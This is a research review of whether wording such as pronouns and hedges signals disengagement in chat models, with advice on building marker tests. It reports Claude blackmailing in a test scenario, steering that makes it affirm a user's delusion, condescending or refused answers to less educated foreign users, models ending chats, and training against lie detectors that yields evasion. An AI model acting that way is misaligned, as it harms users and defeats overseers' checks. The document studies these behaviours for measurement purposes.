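The message the victim receives can still be polite. In an unsteered example of the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector was highly active as Claude planned the threat, but the email it wrote included the line "Perhaps we could discuss the technical implications of these restrictions". The hedge, the "we" and the suggestion of a discussion are marks of courtesy, so a program that counted them would rate this blackmail email as considerate.

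The "loving" vector comes closest to a stance toward the user. Its activity rose just before Claude's reply in all eight conversations in a test set, including one in which the user complained that the last answer was useless. Changing the vector's strength altered both Claude's warmth and its position, but more of it didn't mean better treatment. When a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters, Claude normally suggested, politely, that these were coincidences. With the vector added, it called the paintings a gift and encouraged the belief. Subtracting the vector made Claude reject the belief more bluntly.

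Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that moment, and that the same vectors serve for Claude, the user and characters in stories. The "loving" vector therefore shouldn't be read as Claude's feeling for a particular user. They also looked for a lasting emotional state belonging to one speaker. A classifier seemed to detect one in specially written dialogues, but in ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content. The moment-to-moment activity they did find is unlike the distress that makes a person say "I" more often for weeks, though a lasting state could exist in a form that their methods don't detect.

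Post-training also raised the activity of Claude's "reflective" and "gloomy" vectors and lowered that of "playful" and "enthusiastic". The changes were very similar for neutral and emotionally charged prompts (a correlation of 0.90), so a subdued reply may result from Claude's general training and have nothing to do with who is asking.

### What "I" could refer to

When a model writes "I suggested calling her earlier", the "I" simply identifies the source of an earlier message. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested whether models internally mark a message's source. They presented each of 150 short descriptions as the assistant's message, the user's message or a system message (which usually contains a developer's instructions). The words were identical each time, so any difference in the activations had to come from the role.

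They measured the distance *D* between the activations for each pair of roles, then calculated a ratio for the assistant:

$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU} + D_{AS})/2}$$

*A*, *U* and *S* stand for assistant, user and system. If the user and system versions are 2 units apart and the assistant version is 10 units from each, the ratio is 0.2. A low ratio means the model represents the user and system versions similarly and the assistant version differently. Li, Li and colleagues said a model had a *self-index* if the assistant's ratio was reliably lower than the equivalent ratios for the other roles, in at least one layer after the first third of the network.

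Of 25 open-weight models, 13 had a self-index. Seven of those 13 could identify their own messages when asked who had written them, while none of the 12 models without a self-index could. This pattern would have a probability of 0.004 if the two abilities were unrelated.

The researchers then edited the activations to give the assistant's message the values it would have had as a user's message, and the models almost stopped claiming to have written it. The reverse edit made models more likely to claim a user's message, though in some cases only slightly. The edits also affected a guessing game in which a model had to work out whose turn it was from who had written an earlier message. In the versions of the game that worked without edits, every effect on the model's role was in the predicted direction. The mark therefore influences what some models do, even when nobody asks them who wrote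 a message.

This gives "I" something to refer to in those models, which is the assistant's side of the current conversation rather than the network that produced the words. Li, Li and colleagues supplied the test messages themselves, and a model with a self-index marked them as its own because of where they appeared. Formatting also affected the result. Qwen3.8-27B's chat template normally adds an empty reasoning block to the assistant's messages. Without that block, the probability that the model identified such a message as its own fell from 0.79 to 0.10 when it answered without reasoning first.

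The study also provides little evidence about how often a model uses "I", because the test messages contained no first- or second-person words. The 12 models without a self-index are also chat models, and nothing suggests that they avoid the word. A direct test would remove the mark while a model gives advice about the friend and check whether "I can help you plan it" becomes less common.

To support the statement "I care about you" with measurements inside the model, researchers would need to find a representation of caring that belongs to the assistant and is directed at this user. A sign that the assistant wrote the words would not be enough. Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotion vectors specific to Claude's own character, though they couldn't rule them out.

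### Feelings, and models that outsiders can't open

Steering can show that a representation causes a behaviour, but not that the model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues say their results don't imply that Claude has any subjective experience, and Li, Li and colleagues set the question aside. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that the Anthropic findings also don't demonstrate emotion as biologists understand it. Fear in an animal changes its attention, the speed of its decisions and its motivation together, whereas the vectors in Claude change its output without these wider changes.

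Steering requires control of the network itself, which outside researchers don't have for most of the leading models. Anthropic could run these experiments on Claude, but an independent group could not repeat them without the company's help.

Outsiders also can't safely assume that a closed model resembles an open one. Qwen3.8-27B has a self-index, but Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B do not, even though all three have the same architecture. Since such a basic feature can differ between versions from one developer, researchers have to test any link between wording and activations in each model. With a closed model, they can still ask a question repeatedly and check whether the model hedges more when its answers vary.

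## Refusals, condescension and ended chats as signs of disengagement

A user may suspect that a chat model has lost interest when its replies become short, vague or formal. To test whether such wording indicates disengagement, an investigator has to compare it with the model's actions, such as refusing a request, giving some users worse answers or ending the chat. Researchers have recorded all three, and although most did not also count pronouns or hedges, their published transcripts give some idea of what a count would find.

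### Brevity, refusal and withdrawal

Suppose a user asks whether to call an estranged friend and gets less help than they hoped for. There are at least three possible reasons, and it can be hard to tell from one reply which applies.

| Reason | Possible reply | Markers to expect | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity: the model answers in few words | "Yes, call her today." | Few markers of any kind | A follow-up question gets a full answer |
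| Refusal by rule: a developer has trained or told the model not to answer | "I'm sorry, I can only help with your bank account." | "I", an apology, perhaps a disclaimer | Every user gets the same refusal |
| Withdrawal: the model could answer and no rule stops it, but it holds back or tries to leave | "Perhaps it's best to leave this for now." | Fewer "I"s and "you"s and more hedges, if verbal immediacy applies | Other users get an answer, or the model leaves when it can |

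Only withdrawal is disengagement, but other things can easily look like it. In Miller's experiment, a few style rules halved the length of Claude's replies and removed almost every "I".

Some models seem to prefer less work. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the one they chose. The models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing, than when it was creative. They also preferred explaining concepts to giving relationship advice, and liked well-written prompts. But a model that chooses shorter tasks won't necessarily put less effort into a task the user has already set.

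### Giving models a way out

A more direct way to look for withdrawal is to offer the model an exit. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, tried three methods:

- a tool that the model could call to switch to a new conversation;
- a code word, SWITCHCONVERSATION, that it could write at any time;
- a "well-being check", a message inserted after the model's reply that asked it to choose between continuing and switching.

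All three told the model that its choice wouldn't affect the current conversation, so the researchers were recording a stated wish to leave. Qwen2.5 7B didn't always understand this. In one case it called the tool 13 times before writing the story the user had requested.

Ensign and colleagues had three open models respond to the user messages in real ChatGPT conversations. Depending on the model and method, between 0.28% and 32% of conversations contained an apparent exit. Some of these were errors. For example, if the user had been asking for translations, Qwen might try to translate the well-being check. Such errors made up 22% of Qwen's apparent exits in one dataset. The earlier replies in each conversation came from ChatGPT, not the model under test, which may have inflated the rates by up to four times. After allowing for both problems, Ensign and colleagues estimate true rates of between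 0.06% and 7%.

BailBench is a set of 1,630 prompts based on situations in which Qwen had left the chat. The median exit rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open models. About 90% of the prompts are harmful requests, so these figures are weak evidence of how often models would leave ordinary chats.

The method affected both how often a model left and which prompts it left after. The order of the options could also matter. One small model, Hermes 3 Llama 3.2 3B, chose to leave after 59% of harmless requests when the check mentioned leaving first, and after 11% when it mentioned continuing first. This model was unusual, but its results show why an exit rate needs a control. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which reuses BailBench, includes the same harmless requests because a well-behaved model should never leave after one.

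Models ended chats when users abused them or asked for something harmful, but also when users wrote in capitals, raised "gross" subjects or pretended to be the assistant. Qwen sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out a mistake, and its stated reason was that leaving would prevent it from giving the user more wrong information. Such explanations can be unreliable, but ending a chat doesn't have to mean dislike of the user.

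Ending a chat may not show that the model wants to leave. As a control, Ensign and colleagues gave Qwen a tool that only produced a random word, and Qwen used it to avoid answering questions directly. It may have ended some chats for the same reason.

### Leaving without refusing

In up to 13% of the real conversations, depending on the model and method, a model chose to leave without having refused anything. This figure is uncertain for the tool and the code word, because a model that used either might write nothing else, and there would be no reply to classify. Ensign and colleagues therefore ran the same prompts without an exit and multiplied two probabilities:

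$$P(\text{exit without refusal}) \approx P(\text{exit}) \times P(\text{no refusal})$$

The formula assumes that exits and refusals are independent for a given prompt. If a model exits half the time and refuses half the time, the formula gives 25%. But if the model exits only when it would otherwise have refused, the true figure is zero. The well-being check avoids this problem because it comes after a complete reply.

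*Jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, provide stronger evidence that the two behaviours differ. In two Qwen models, jailbreaks reduced refusals but tended to increase exits. With some jailbreaks, the estimated rate of exits without a refusal reached 34%, compared with 0% to 2% normally.

A model can also refuse a request without ending the chat. When a user claimed to have planted a bomb in a crowded building and asked for help covering it up, a model refused but didn't end the chat. Ensign and colleagues suggest it stayed because it might talk the user out of the plan. Phrases like "I can't help with that" are therefore a poor sign that a model is about to leave.

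### Chats that Claude can end

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end chats. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) presents the feature as a precaution in case AI models have welfare that matters. Claude may end a chat only when the user asks it to, or as a last resort after several attempts to redirect a user who is abusive or keeps making harmful requests. Anthropic instructs it not to do so if someone might be in imminent danger. The user can immediately start a new chat or edit an earlier message. A reporter for The Decoder tried to provoke Claude into ending a chat, but it kept responding (*Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*).

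The decision followed tests that Anthropic describes in the system card for the Claude 4 models, its published report on their behaviour and safety. A program screened 250,000 conversations with early users and found signs of distress from Claude in 0.55% of them, most often after repeated requests for harmful content. Another Claude model then played 850 simulated users in conversations that Claude could end. Claude most often ended those involving harmful content, privacy violations or sexual content, and seldom ended those about coding or legal advice.

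The system card includes one of these conversations as a representative example. The simulated user insults Claude, Claude offers to help, the user insults it again, and Claude ends the chat. The pronoun counts for Claude's two messages are as follows.

| | First reply (50 words) | Last message (74 words) |
|---|---|---|
| "I", "me", "my" | 7 (14%) | 7 (9%) |
| "You" | 4 (8%) | 4 (5%) |
| "We", "us", "our" | 1 (2%) | 3 (4%) |

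The rates of "I" and "you" fell only because the last message was longer, though verbal immediacy would also predict a fall when a speaker is withdrawing. The rate of "we" rose. Even at 9%, Claude's rate of "I" was far above GPT-4-Turbo's 1.7% in the forum study by Saha and colleagues, so a search for impersonal replies would miss this message. The clearest sign of withdrawal is Claude's statement that it didn't think continuing would "be productive for either of us". One example can't establish a pattern, but it shows that a model can withdraw in warm, personal language.

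Records from the released product would be harder to interpret. According to Ensign and colleagues, the instructions for Claude's exit tool require Claude to give an explicit warning before using it. Warnings would predict ended chats very well simply because Anthropic asked for them.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) further complicated the interpretation of ended chats. Since November 12, 2026, the policy has also covered users' abuse of the models. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), Anthropic said the rule applies only to "extreme cases where users repeatedly act cruelly toward our models". Sood's *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (2026) reports that the rule is enforced mainly by ending the chat and that ordinary frustration is exempt. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained,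 Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) adds that Claude may end chats in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as well as on its chat site. When Claude ends a chat now, it may be enforcing a company rule, which is closer to a rule-based refusal than to withdrawal.

Claude can also give up on a task without ending the chat. *Section 5*, an outside summary of Anthropic's welfare assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, mentions several reports of the model calling a task difficult and refusing to continue. These cases could help test markers of disengagement if someone confirmed that the model could do the tasks.

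### The same question from different users

Withdrawal is easier to identify when a model answers a question for one user and not for another. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The users included Dr. Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston, and Alexei, who had little schooling, lived in a Russian village and wrote in broken English. The study tested versions of GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and Claude Opus from 2024 or earlier.

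In one experiment, the biographies came in pairs that differed in education but had the same country, hobbies and other details. The table shows the share of science questions each model answered correctly.

| User | Claude Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 95.6% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| US, highly educated | 94.1% | 95.4% | 67.4% |
| US, less educated | 91.7% | 96.2% | 74.3% |
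| Iran, highly educated | 94.8% | 96.0% | 77.0% |
| Iran, less educated | 69.3% | 95.4% | 66.0% |

Claude did 25.5 percentage points worse for the less educated Iranian than for the highly educated one. The gap between the two Americans was only 2.4 points. GPT-4 showed no significant differences here. Llama did worse with every biography, including the highly educated American's, so some of its errors probably came from the extra text in the prompt.

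Refusals count against accuracy, and they explain part of Claude's decline. Across the experiments, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography and 3% to 4% for the other groups. GPT-4 and Llama refused less than 2% of questions from every group.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users. The figure was below 1% for highly educated users and for the other models. If the share was the same for less educated foreign users, about 5% of Claude's replies to them were condescending refusals. This estimate is approximate because some of the published examples do answer the question.

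In several of these replies, Claude seems less withdrawn than confused about whose role it was playing. Asked about investing, it wrote, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." In another reply, it said it was better at car repair and whittling, the hobbies of Jimmy, a Texan user with little schooling. Claude may have continued in the voice of the biography and given the answer it expected from such a person. If so, the "I" in these replies refers to the person in the biography and can't show how Claude relates to the user. A real user would still get no answer and could reasonably feel mocked.

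Other refusals came from Claude as an assistant. One science question asked which bombs release much of their energy as heat. With no biography, Claude answered "nuclear" and explained why, without using "I" or "you". With Alexei's biography, it declined in 52 words that included four "I"s, a "we" and a "your", and suggested, "Perhaps we could talk about your interests in fishing". The unhelpful reply used more personal language, much as the blackmail email in Anthropic's study of emotion concepts was polite. A score based on verbal immediacy would therefore wrongly rank the refusal above the answer.

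These models are several generations old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones. The method is still useful because an answer to one user proves the model was able to answer.

### How different companies' models refuse

The wording of a refusal also depends on who built the model. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) had a scripted user press 60 models for something they shouldn't provide, such as a doctor's note for a sick day the user hadn't taken. The user repeated the demand over four turns. Six language models then labelled whether each model gave in and how it refused or complied.

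When refusing, Anthropic's models tended to name the user's feeling, give a warning and offer an alternative. OpenAI's models did all three less often and almost never cited their own rules. Google's models often referred to themselves and to being an AI. An investigator who treated such disclaimers as a sign of disengagement might therefore conclude that Google's models were less engaged, when they had only learned a different style of refusal.

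Parikh also tried simple word searches. Results from a search for self-reference correlated at 0.75 with how often the judges said a model cited itself, and results from a search for empathic phrases correlated at 0.71 with judged empathy. Word counts can therefore pick up how a model responds under pressure, but these correlations don't show whether the wording predicts what the model will do next.

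### Checking the wording against exits

Ensign and colleagues didn't count pronouns or hedges, but they published their BailBench logs, so someone else could. In the runs with the well-being check, a model first replied to the prompt and then chose whether to leave, and it did this ten times for each prompt. An investigator could count a marker in each reply and fit this equation:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{leave})}{P(\text{stay})} = a_p + b\,(\text{marker rate}) + c\,(\text{refusal}) + d\,(\text{length})$$

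*a_p* is a separate baseline for each prompt, so the equation compares only replies to the same prompt and the topic can't explain the result. "Refusal" is 1 if the reply refuses and 0 otherwise. If *b* is reliably above or below zero, the marker helps predict leaving even after allowing for refusals and length. Prompts where a model always or never left the chat contribute nothing to the estimate, and with exit rates around 2%, that would probably be most of them. The investigator would need many models, or more replies to the prompts that sometimes lead to an exit.

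Even if cold replies are linked to exits, the wording might reveal an existing tendency to leave, or it might cause the exit, because the model's own reply is in its context when it answers the check. Ensign and colleagues found that models left more often when the reply in the conversation came from GPT-4, and they suspect that GPT-4's stock refusal was partly responsible. An investigator could test whether wording causes exits by rewording the reply without changing its content and then repeating the check.

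The biography experiment would need different questions. The models had to give only one of the listed answers, so a normal reply has few words to count, and an "I" might indicate a refusal only because the model had written a sentence instead of a listed answer. An open question would work better, such as whether to call an estranged friend. If Sharon and Alexei both asked it, judges who hadn't seen the biographies could rate how much usable advice each received, and the investigator could check whether the replies with less advice also had fewer "you"s or more hedges.

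## Building a marker test and working out its error rate

Suppose a company updates its chat model, and an investigator wants to know whether the new version is more evasive when users ask for personal advice. The investigator can't tell from the hedges in a few transcripts, because topic, formatting and the user's wording also affect how much a model hedges. A planned test can control most of these influences at little cost.

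### Designing the test

The investigator should first write down what a positive result would show. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends naming a measure after what it records, not the human trait it resembles. In Lin's main example, a test of "LLM selfhood" becomes a test of "self-referential response consistency". Here the test measures the rate of hedging, and the investigator needs evidence to infer from that rate that the new version avoids recommendations it could give.

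The next step is to write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. Both prompts might describe the same estranged friend in the same words, but one ends with "Should I call her?" and the other with "What are the arguments for and against calling her?" A candid model should answer the first with a recommendation and the second with a set of considerations, while an evasive one will tend to answer both the same way.

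The second prompt also helps detect a general change of style. Suppose the old version uses 0.8 hedges per 100 words when asked for a recommendation and 1.4 when asked for arguments. If the new version uses 1.3 and 1.9, hedging has risen equally for both, which suggests a change of style. If it uses 1.3 and 1.4, hedging has risen only for recommendations, which is better evidence of evasion, although the model might also have become less sure of its advice.

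Leaving out the setting doesn't make a prompt neutral. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared models' replies in several settings, including news, school and Reddit, and found hedges were most common in the supposedly neutral one. So the best baseline for the new version is the old version's replies to the same prompts.

Length and format should also stay the same. Liu and Ren asked for 80 to 150 words of plain prose without lists, partly so that every reply had sentences to label. However, a fixed length would hide disengagement that appears as shorter replies, so an investigator studying effort should leave the length free and report it.

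Letting a model reason before it answers can hide a change in its behavior. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, then asked them about other matters, such as whether they would accept more access than a task required. With reasoning off, a version trained on three-quarters harmful answers gave acceptable replies 30 percentage points less often than one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the difference was about one point, too small to distinguish from chance. Kaplan didn't count hedges, but a marker test could miss a change in the same way, so it's worth running the test with reasoning both on and off.

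Each prompt needs several replies, each from a new conversation, because a model's wording varies by chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which collecting two replies per question instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and four replies halve it. In that example, more replies can't reduce the variance by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. After a few replies per prompt, writing more prompts is usually better. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are, because this can change the behaviour under study.

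A program can then count the hedges per 100 words. In the detective game by Candussio and colleagues, the guilty suspect hedged about twice as often as the innocent one (0.51 against 0.25 hedges per 100 words). The program should match whole words. Candussio and colleagues searched for strings of letters, so their program would find "penso" ("I think") inside the common phrase "in compenso" ("on the other hand").

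The conversation should be the unit of analysis, because replies in the same conversation share a user, a topic and a history. The simplest method is to average the hedging within each conversation and then compare those averages. Miller shows how much such grouping can matter, using a reading test with many questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty in an average, so the test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many unrelated questions.

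Before comparing the two versions, the investigator should compare the old version with itself. Kaplan did this by collecting two independent samples of answers to the same questions. With 180 prompts about self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about three percentage points, so a three-point difference between versions would have been within normal variation. Results for the same unmodified model also varied by up to about three points between server instances, which is a reason to run both versions under the same conditions.

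Finally, people should label a subset of the replies as evasive or candid without knowing which version wrote them, though they won't always agree. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had three people per language rate how certain GPT-4o's answers sounded. Agreement ranged from 0.26 in Mandarin to 0.45 in English, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Raters mostly agreed about weak expressions such as "I think" and disagreed more about whether an expression was moderate or strong. Human checks may therefore be more reliable for hedges than for boosters.

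Testing ten unrelated markers at the usual 5% threshold gives about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The investigator can avoid this by choosing one main marker in advance, or can adjust the results for the number of tests using *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models.

### What one hedged reply shows

In the detective game, hedges appeared in 29.8% of the guilty suspect's replies and 16.6% of the innocent suspect's. Suppose the same rates apply to evasive and candid replies in ordinary chats. This assumption favors the test, because the guilty suspect had instructions to divert some questions.

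The meaning of a hedge then depends on the *base rate*, the share of all replies that are evasive. If it's 5%, then 1,000 replies include 50 evasive ones, of which about 15 contain a hedge. They also include 950 candid ones, of which about 158 contain a hedge. Only 15 of the 173 hedged replies are evasive:

$$P(\text{evasive} \mid \text{hedged}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.298}{0.05 \times 0.298 + 0.95 \times 0.166} \approx 8.6\%$$

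If half of all replies are evasive, the result is very different:

$$P(\text{evasive} \mid \text{hedged}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.298}{0.5 \times 0.298 + 0.5 \times 0.166} \approx 64.2\%$$

The same calculation for replies without a hedge gives the last column below.

| Base rate of evasion | Chance that a hedged reply is evasive | Chance that an unhedged reply is evasive |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.6% | 4.2% |
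| 50% | 64.2% | 45.7% |

In both rows, a hedge multiplies the odds of evasion by about 1.8. The 64.2% looks more convincing mainly because the base rate in that row is 50%. At the lower base rate, someone who treated every hedged reply as evasive would be wrong about 91% of them and miss 35 of the 50 evasive replies.

Hedges in several replies from the same conversation may be closer to one piece of evidence than several, because a delicate subject could easily have caused them all. Suppose a model is evasive throughout 5% of its conversations and candid throughout the rest. If five replies in a row contain hedges and each counts as separate evidence, the probability of evasion rises to about 50%. That estimate is too high if the subject caused all five hedges.

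### What averages can detect

A comparison of two versions doesn't require a verdict on any single reply. Chance differences between replies tend to cancel out in an average, so even a weak marker can reveal a change if the sample is large enough. Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and *K* is the number of replies each version gives to each prompt. ω² measures how much the true difference between versions varies from prompt to prompt, and σ² measures how much a version's replies to the same prompt vary. The values 1.96 and 0.84 set a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

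The table applies this to the hedge rates from the game. The old version is evasive in 5% of its replies, so 17.3% of all its replies contain a hedge. Each version answers a separate set of prompts once.

| Evasive replies, new version | Replies with a hedge, new version | Replies needed from each version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.9% | about 52,000 |
| 20% | 19.2% | about 6,000 |
| 50% | 23.2% | about 700 |

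A few thousand replies can therefore reveal a large rise in evasion, even though a hedge is weak evidence about any one of them. Giving both versions the same prompts would usually reduce the number of replies needed, because some prompts produce more hedges than others for either version. Collecting several replies per prompt would help too. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from 1 to 10 replies per question lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

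The formula is also useful when a test finds no difference. A test with 700 replies from each version could easily miss a doubling in evasion, so a report of "no change" should include how large a change the test could have missed.

Detecting a change in hedging is easier than explaining it. The rise from 17.3% to 19.2% in the second row would also occur if evasion stayed at 5% and candid replies became slightly more cautious, with 18.7% containing a hedge instead of 16.6%. A larger sample wouldn't distinguish this from a rise in evasion, but the paired request for arguments would help, as would fresh human labels for the new version.

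An investigator might try to convert the hedge rate into a rate of evasion. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which appears in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), does this for any imperfect detector:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

The detector flags a share *p* of all replies. It flags a share *q*₁ of the evasive replies and passes a share *q*₀ of the candid ones, and θ is the estimated share of replies that are evasive. For hedges, *q*₁ is 0.298 and *q*₀ is 0.834, so the formula's denominator, *q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1, is only 0.132. Dividing by this multiplies any error in *p* by about 7.6. If candid replies had become more cautious, as in the example above, the estimate would be 20% evasion when the true figure was still 5%.

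### When a judged score is worth its price

Once the replies exist, a laptop can quickly count words in thousands of them. Liu and Ren's stance-flexibility benchmark needed 520 replies from each model and 1,560 calls to judge models: 1,040 to label sentences and 520 to label the overall position of each reply. Testing eight models took 12,480 judge calls. Five replies per prompt instead of one would have raised the total to 62,400.

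A judge is worth using when the inference depends on meaning, such as whether a reply answers the question. Liu and Ren's models often gave opinions without writing "I think", and in the therapy data the judged score was more closely related to clients' symptoms than the word count was. A judge can also catch an unhedged answer to a question the user didn't ask.

To estimate how common evasive replies are, the investigator should send the judge a random sample of all replies, not only the hedged ones. In the example with 1,000 replies, sending only the hedged ones would cut the number of calls from 1,000 to 173, but even a perfect judge would then find only 15 of the 50 evasive replies. Although a random sample of 173 would contain fewer evasive replies, about nine, it would give a fair estimate of their rate.

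Judges also make errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that correctly labels 90% of positive cases and 70% of negative ones. If this judge were used to detect evasion and 5% of replies were evasive, it would flag 33% of them all. The Rogan–Gladen formula can correct that figure, but only if people have labelled enough replies to estimate the judge's error rates. A random sample of 200 would contain only about ten evasive replies, too few for a good estimate of the share the judge detects.

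Kaplan argues that a judge's biases matter less when comparing versions, because biases that are the same for both cancel out. This is only partly true for a judge that labels each reply evasive or candid. Equal error rates can't create a difference where none exists, but they do shrink a real one. With the judge above, a true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as 6.

The error rates may also differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judge models mark answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. He measured each judge's quality by adding *q*₀ and *q*₁ and subtracting 1, so 0 means the judge's labels carry no information and 1 means they are perfect. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models made the more accurate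 one appear less accurate, with high apparent confidence. An investigator should therefore check the judge against human labels separately for each version.

A judge may also force a label onto a reply that fits none of the categories. Kaplan's judge did this when a model mistakenly answered as if the question were about the user. But in his tests the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the random variation, and most of the rest came from the models. Extra questions would have improved precision more than a better judge, but they wouldn't have corrected a consistent bias, so human labels are still necessary.

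### When a marker becomes a training target

A developer who learns that hedges sometimes accompany evasion might train a model to use fewer of them. The model could learn to give clearer recommendations or just to drop the hedges. In the second case, "People in this position may find it useful to call" would become "People in this position find it useful to call", which sounds more confident but still doesn't say whether this user should call. If training lowered the rate of hedging in evasive replies to 16.6%, the same as in candid ones, a hedge would no longer be evidence of evasion.

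This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people optimize for it. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that training with a lie detector can make a model either more honest or better at evading the detector, depending on the training conditions.

Training can affect a marker even if no developer targets it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that the people whose preferences guide training were biased against expressions of uncertainty, and traced models' overconfident wording to that stage of training. Training was therefore already discouraging hedges for reasons unrelated to evasion.

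Developers who want to keep using a marker as a check should leave it out of the training rewards. They also need a separate test of behaviour, such as asking a follow-up question and recording whether the model answers it. If hedges become rarer after an update but the model still avoids follow-up questions, training has probably changed only the wording.

### Languages other than English

English word lists depend on English grammar. In Italian, as in Spanish, verb endings often take the place of "I" and "you". "I think you should call her" can be translated as "Penso che dovresti chiamarla", with "her" attached to the last verb. A program searching for separate pronouns would find none. The Italian sentence also has four words instead of six, so even a correct pronoun count would give a different rate per 100 words.

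One remedy is to count verb forms. The Italian version of LIWC has separate categories for verbs in each person, and *Examining the Impact of COVID-19 Lockdown in Wuhan and Lombardy* treated them as equivalent to pronouns. This works less well for formal address, because Italian uses third-person verbs for the formal "you". A program could misclassify the formal version of the advice, "Penso che dovrebbe chiamarla", as advice for somebody else.

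The form of address can change the hedge count. The list that Candussio and colleagues used includes the formal "dovrebbe" but not the informal "dovresti", although both mean "should". The formal sentence would therefore be counted as having two hedges and the informal version only one, even though they don't differ in doubt or candour.

Counting only pronouns written as separate words can also mislead. Turkish marks the speaker through verb and possessive endings, and speakers often add a separate "I" for emphasis or contrast. *Affective language and transdiagnostic symptom burden in clinically referred adolescents*, a study of Turkish speakers, found no relation between participants' symptoms and the first-person words its dictionary detected. These words may have reflected emphasis as much as attention to oneself.

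In German, "Sie sollten sie anrufen" can mean "You should call her", where the capitalized "Sie" is the formal "you" and "sie" is "her". LIWC ignores capitals, so it can't tell the two apart, as *Beyond English* points out. Taking capitals into account wouldn't fully solve this, because the first word of a sentence is always capitalized.

Formal address may also look like coldness to someone used to English. *In What Languages are Generative Language Models the Most Formal?* (2023) used the choice between "tú" and "usted" as a sign of how formal a model's Spanish text was. But a model may use "usted" only because it is the local custom or because the user did, so all the prompts in a test should use the same form.

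Ordinary rates of hedging also differ between languages. When Rathi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to include an expression of certainty or uncertainty in each answer, 59% of the expressions in Japanese were weak, such as "I think", compared with no more than about 4% in English. Strong expressions made up 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. Bilingual participants were more willing to rely on an uncertain-sounding answer in Japanese than in English, so the same hedge may signal less doubt in Japanese. An investigator testing a model in several languages needs a separate word list, baseline and set of human labels for each language.
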